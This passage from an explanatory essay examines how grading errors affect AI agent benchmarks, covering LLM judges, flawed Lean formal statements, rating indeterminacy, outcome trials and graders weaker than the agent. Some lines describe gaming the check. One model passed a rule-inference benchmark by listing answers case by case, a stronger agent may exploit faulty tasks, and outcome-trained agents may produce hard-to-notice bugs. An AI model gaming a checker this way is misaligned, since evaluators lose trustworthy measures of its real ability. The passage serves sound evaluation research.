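These scores also contain errors. A language model grades code quality, and another tool uses a language model to adapt the tests to each agent's solution. A solution must clear every blocker, so each blocker adds a chance of false rejection, as each test suite does when a patch must pass several. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement over other benchmarks, but describe it in one place as a lower rate of false acceptances and in another as fewer misclassifications of both kinds. Maintainers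 could check the criteria by reviewing a mix of passing and failing solutions without knowing the scores.

Even the code a project merged is not a gold standard. Cognition's reference solution differs from the merged code in 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, and Cognition's reviews often found subtle edge cases in the merged code.

### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Formal proof comes closest to a verifier that makes no errors. The agent writes a proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement is true. But as Gupta and Joshi note, the kernel does not check whether the formal statement expresses the intended problem.

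Lean's natural numbers start at zero, for example, and subtraction never goes below it, so 0 − 1 equals 0. Someone might write "n − 1 is less than n for every natural number n" with ordinary subtraction in mind. In Lean the statement is false when n is 0, so no agent can prove it. The opposite mistake is to write a statement that is true only because it covers no cases. Any claim about "every natural number below zero" is true because there are no such numbers, and an agent can prove it in one line.

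Both kinds of fault occur in practice. An audit of five formal benchmarks produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them confirmed by mechanical proof. Some faults inflated scores and others lowered them. Automatic translation also introduces errors. In one system that translated answers into formal statements and then proved them, about 15% of the accepted answers were wrong.

Simpler checkers can have the same problem. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark in which models were supposed to infer a general rule, but the checker tested only their predictions. After training, one model listed the answers case by case on up to 74% of the hard tasks. The checker graded the predictions correctly, but the benchmark was meant to measure whether models could infer the rule.

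Formal statements have a practical advantage over other standards, because a person checking a task usually has to read only the statement and its definitions, which can be far shorter than the proof. One reading covers every agent's attempts at that task. The developer can then drop faulty tasks from both agents' scores. Leaving them in could distort the comparison, even though both agents face the same tasks, because a stronger agent may be more likely to notice an easy way to pass them.

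### Work with no single right verdict

Graders may disagree about whether a comment is toxic or a reply is helpful because the instructions allow more than one reading. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy and compare two ways of asking for a label. The grader either must pick one option (forced choice) or marks every option that seems reasonable (a response set).

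Forced choice makes graders pick "yes" or "no", so nobody can tell from the votes how many would have accepted either answer. Suppose 30% of graders think only "yes" is reasonable for an item, 30% think only "no" is, and 40% think either is. If four-fifths of the last group pick "yes", the item gets 62% "yes" votes, the same as if 62% of graders were sure of "yes" and 38% were sure of "no". Asking more graders would not distinguish the two cases, but adding a "maybe" option for those who find both answers reasonable would.

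Forced labels can also lead a developer to choose the wrong judge. Suppose that 60 of 100 items have a clear answer and 40 could go either way, and that the human graders happened to accept all 40. Judge A gets 54 of the clear items right and accepts all the arguable ones, so it matches the labels on 94 items. Judge B gets all 60 clear items right but rejects the arguable ones, so it matches on only 60. Under the usual validation, the developer would choose A, even though A made six clear errors and B made none.

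Guerdan and colleagues found that this matters in practice when they used five commercial models as judges of toxicity in online comments. The judge selected by a common validation method performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for indeterminacy. They also warn that prediction-powered inference, the family of methods behind random regrading, usually treats a single human rating per item as the truth. For arguable work, it estimates what graders would pick if forced to choose.

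A change in style can then look like a gain. Suppose that for both the old and the new agent, 45% of attempts are clearly right, 35% are clearly wrong and 20% are arguable. If graders accept 40% of the old agent's arguable attempts and 70% of the new agent's, the scores are 53% and 59%. If the graders could mark attempts as arguable, the developer could calculate each score twice, counting those attempts first as failures and then as successes. Both agents would score 45% the first way and 65% the second, with no gain either way.

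### Judging by outcomes

Medical researchers can avoid deciding which test is right by measuring whether patients do better. They randomly assign patients to the old test or the new one, treat them according to the results, and compare how many recover or die, which requires no reference standard. Such a trial can also show that a more accurate test is no more useful, for instance because the extra cases it finds would never have caused harm.

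The drawback is that such a trial must be large. If two tests give different results for 4% of patients, and acting on the new test's result saves one in ten of those patients, deaths fall by only 0.4 percentage points. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 5.0% to 4.6%, the trial needs about 45,000 patients per group. The result also depends on the treatment, because a better test won't reduce deaths if doctors can't treat what it finds.

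The equivalent for agents is to randomly assign real tasks to the old and new versions and record what happens next. A software team could measure how many hours people spend finishing each patch and how often they later reverse it or reopen the issue. A shop could count the customers who write again about the same problem. Detecting a fall in reopened issues from 10% to 8% would take about 3,200 tasks per version.

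In 2025, METR found that open-source developers worked more slowly with AI than without it. The best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own. So a respectable test score did not guarantee that AI would save time, at least for those models and developers.

Outcomes can also mislead. An issue may stay closed because nobody has noticed the bug, and if the new agent's bugs are harder to notice than the old agent's, the error is again differential. Training an agent on the outcome measure would encourage it to produce bugs that are hard to notice. Outcomes also include the work of the people around the agent, so a careful reviewer can hide a decline in the agent's own accuracy.

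### When the agent is better than its graders

Suppose again that the expert accepts 95% of correct attempts and 5% of incorrect ones. If the expert rejects an attempt by a weak agent, the expert is probably right. As the agent improves, the expert's rejections become less likely to be right.

| Agent's true success rate | Rejections per 1,000 attempts | Rejections that are the expert's mistake |
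|---|---|---|
| 40% | 590 | 3% |
| 95% | 95 | 50% |
| 98% | 68 | 72% |

When the agent is as accurate as the expert, half of the expert's rejections are wrong, and when the agent is more accurate, most of them are. A disagreement between the two is then weak evidence of which one made the mistake. The expert would also estimate the success rate of the best agent in the table at 93%, which is five points too low.

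Sometimes the agent can supply evidence that a person can check. During Cognition's audits, an agent found a security vulnerability in code that a project had already merged. People reviewed the finding, and Cognition reported it to the maintainers. A specific claim about a fault is much easier to check than to discover, so nobody had to decide whether the agent or the original developers were better programmers.

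Developers can also set tasks whose answers they know by construction. They might plant a bug in a program, or multiply two large primes and ask the agent for the factors. The labels are right however capable the agent is, but such tasks may not resemble the work the agent will do. For advice or forecasts that nobody can check at the time, developers may have to wait for the outcome.

### Which target a claimed gain refers to

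"The agent improved by ten points" could mean that it passes more of the benchmark's tests, solves more of the issues or writes more code that maintainers would merge. The developer can settle which is meant in advance by writing down the kind of task, what counts as success, who decides and how to treat arguable cases. For example, evidence could refute the claim that the new agent produces more patches that this project's maintainers would merge without changes.

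Grading the same random sample of both agents' attempts by several standards would show whether the choice of standard matters. Suppose the gain is ten points on the original tests, seven on stronger tests and one by maintainers' review. The ten-point gain would support a claim about passing the original tests but not one about mergeable code. If all three gains were about ten points, the choice would hardly matter for this comparison.

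The attempts on which the standards disagree are the most informative to discuss with the people who will rely on the claim. For the patch that printed its warnings correctly but awkwardly, a team that expects to maintain the code for years would probably side with the maintainer, while someone who needs to run the program once would side with the tests. More grading won't settle which standard they should use. If the developer can't say which verdict the claim depends on, the safer report is the FDA's kind, which gives only agreement with a named checker.
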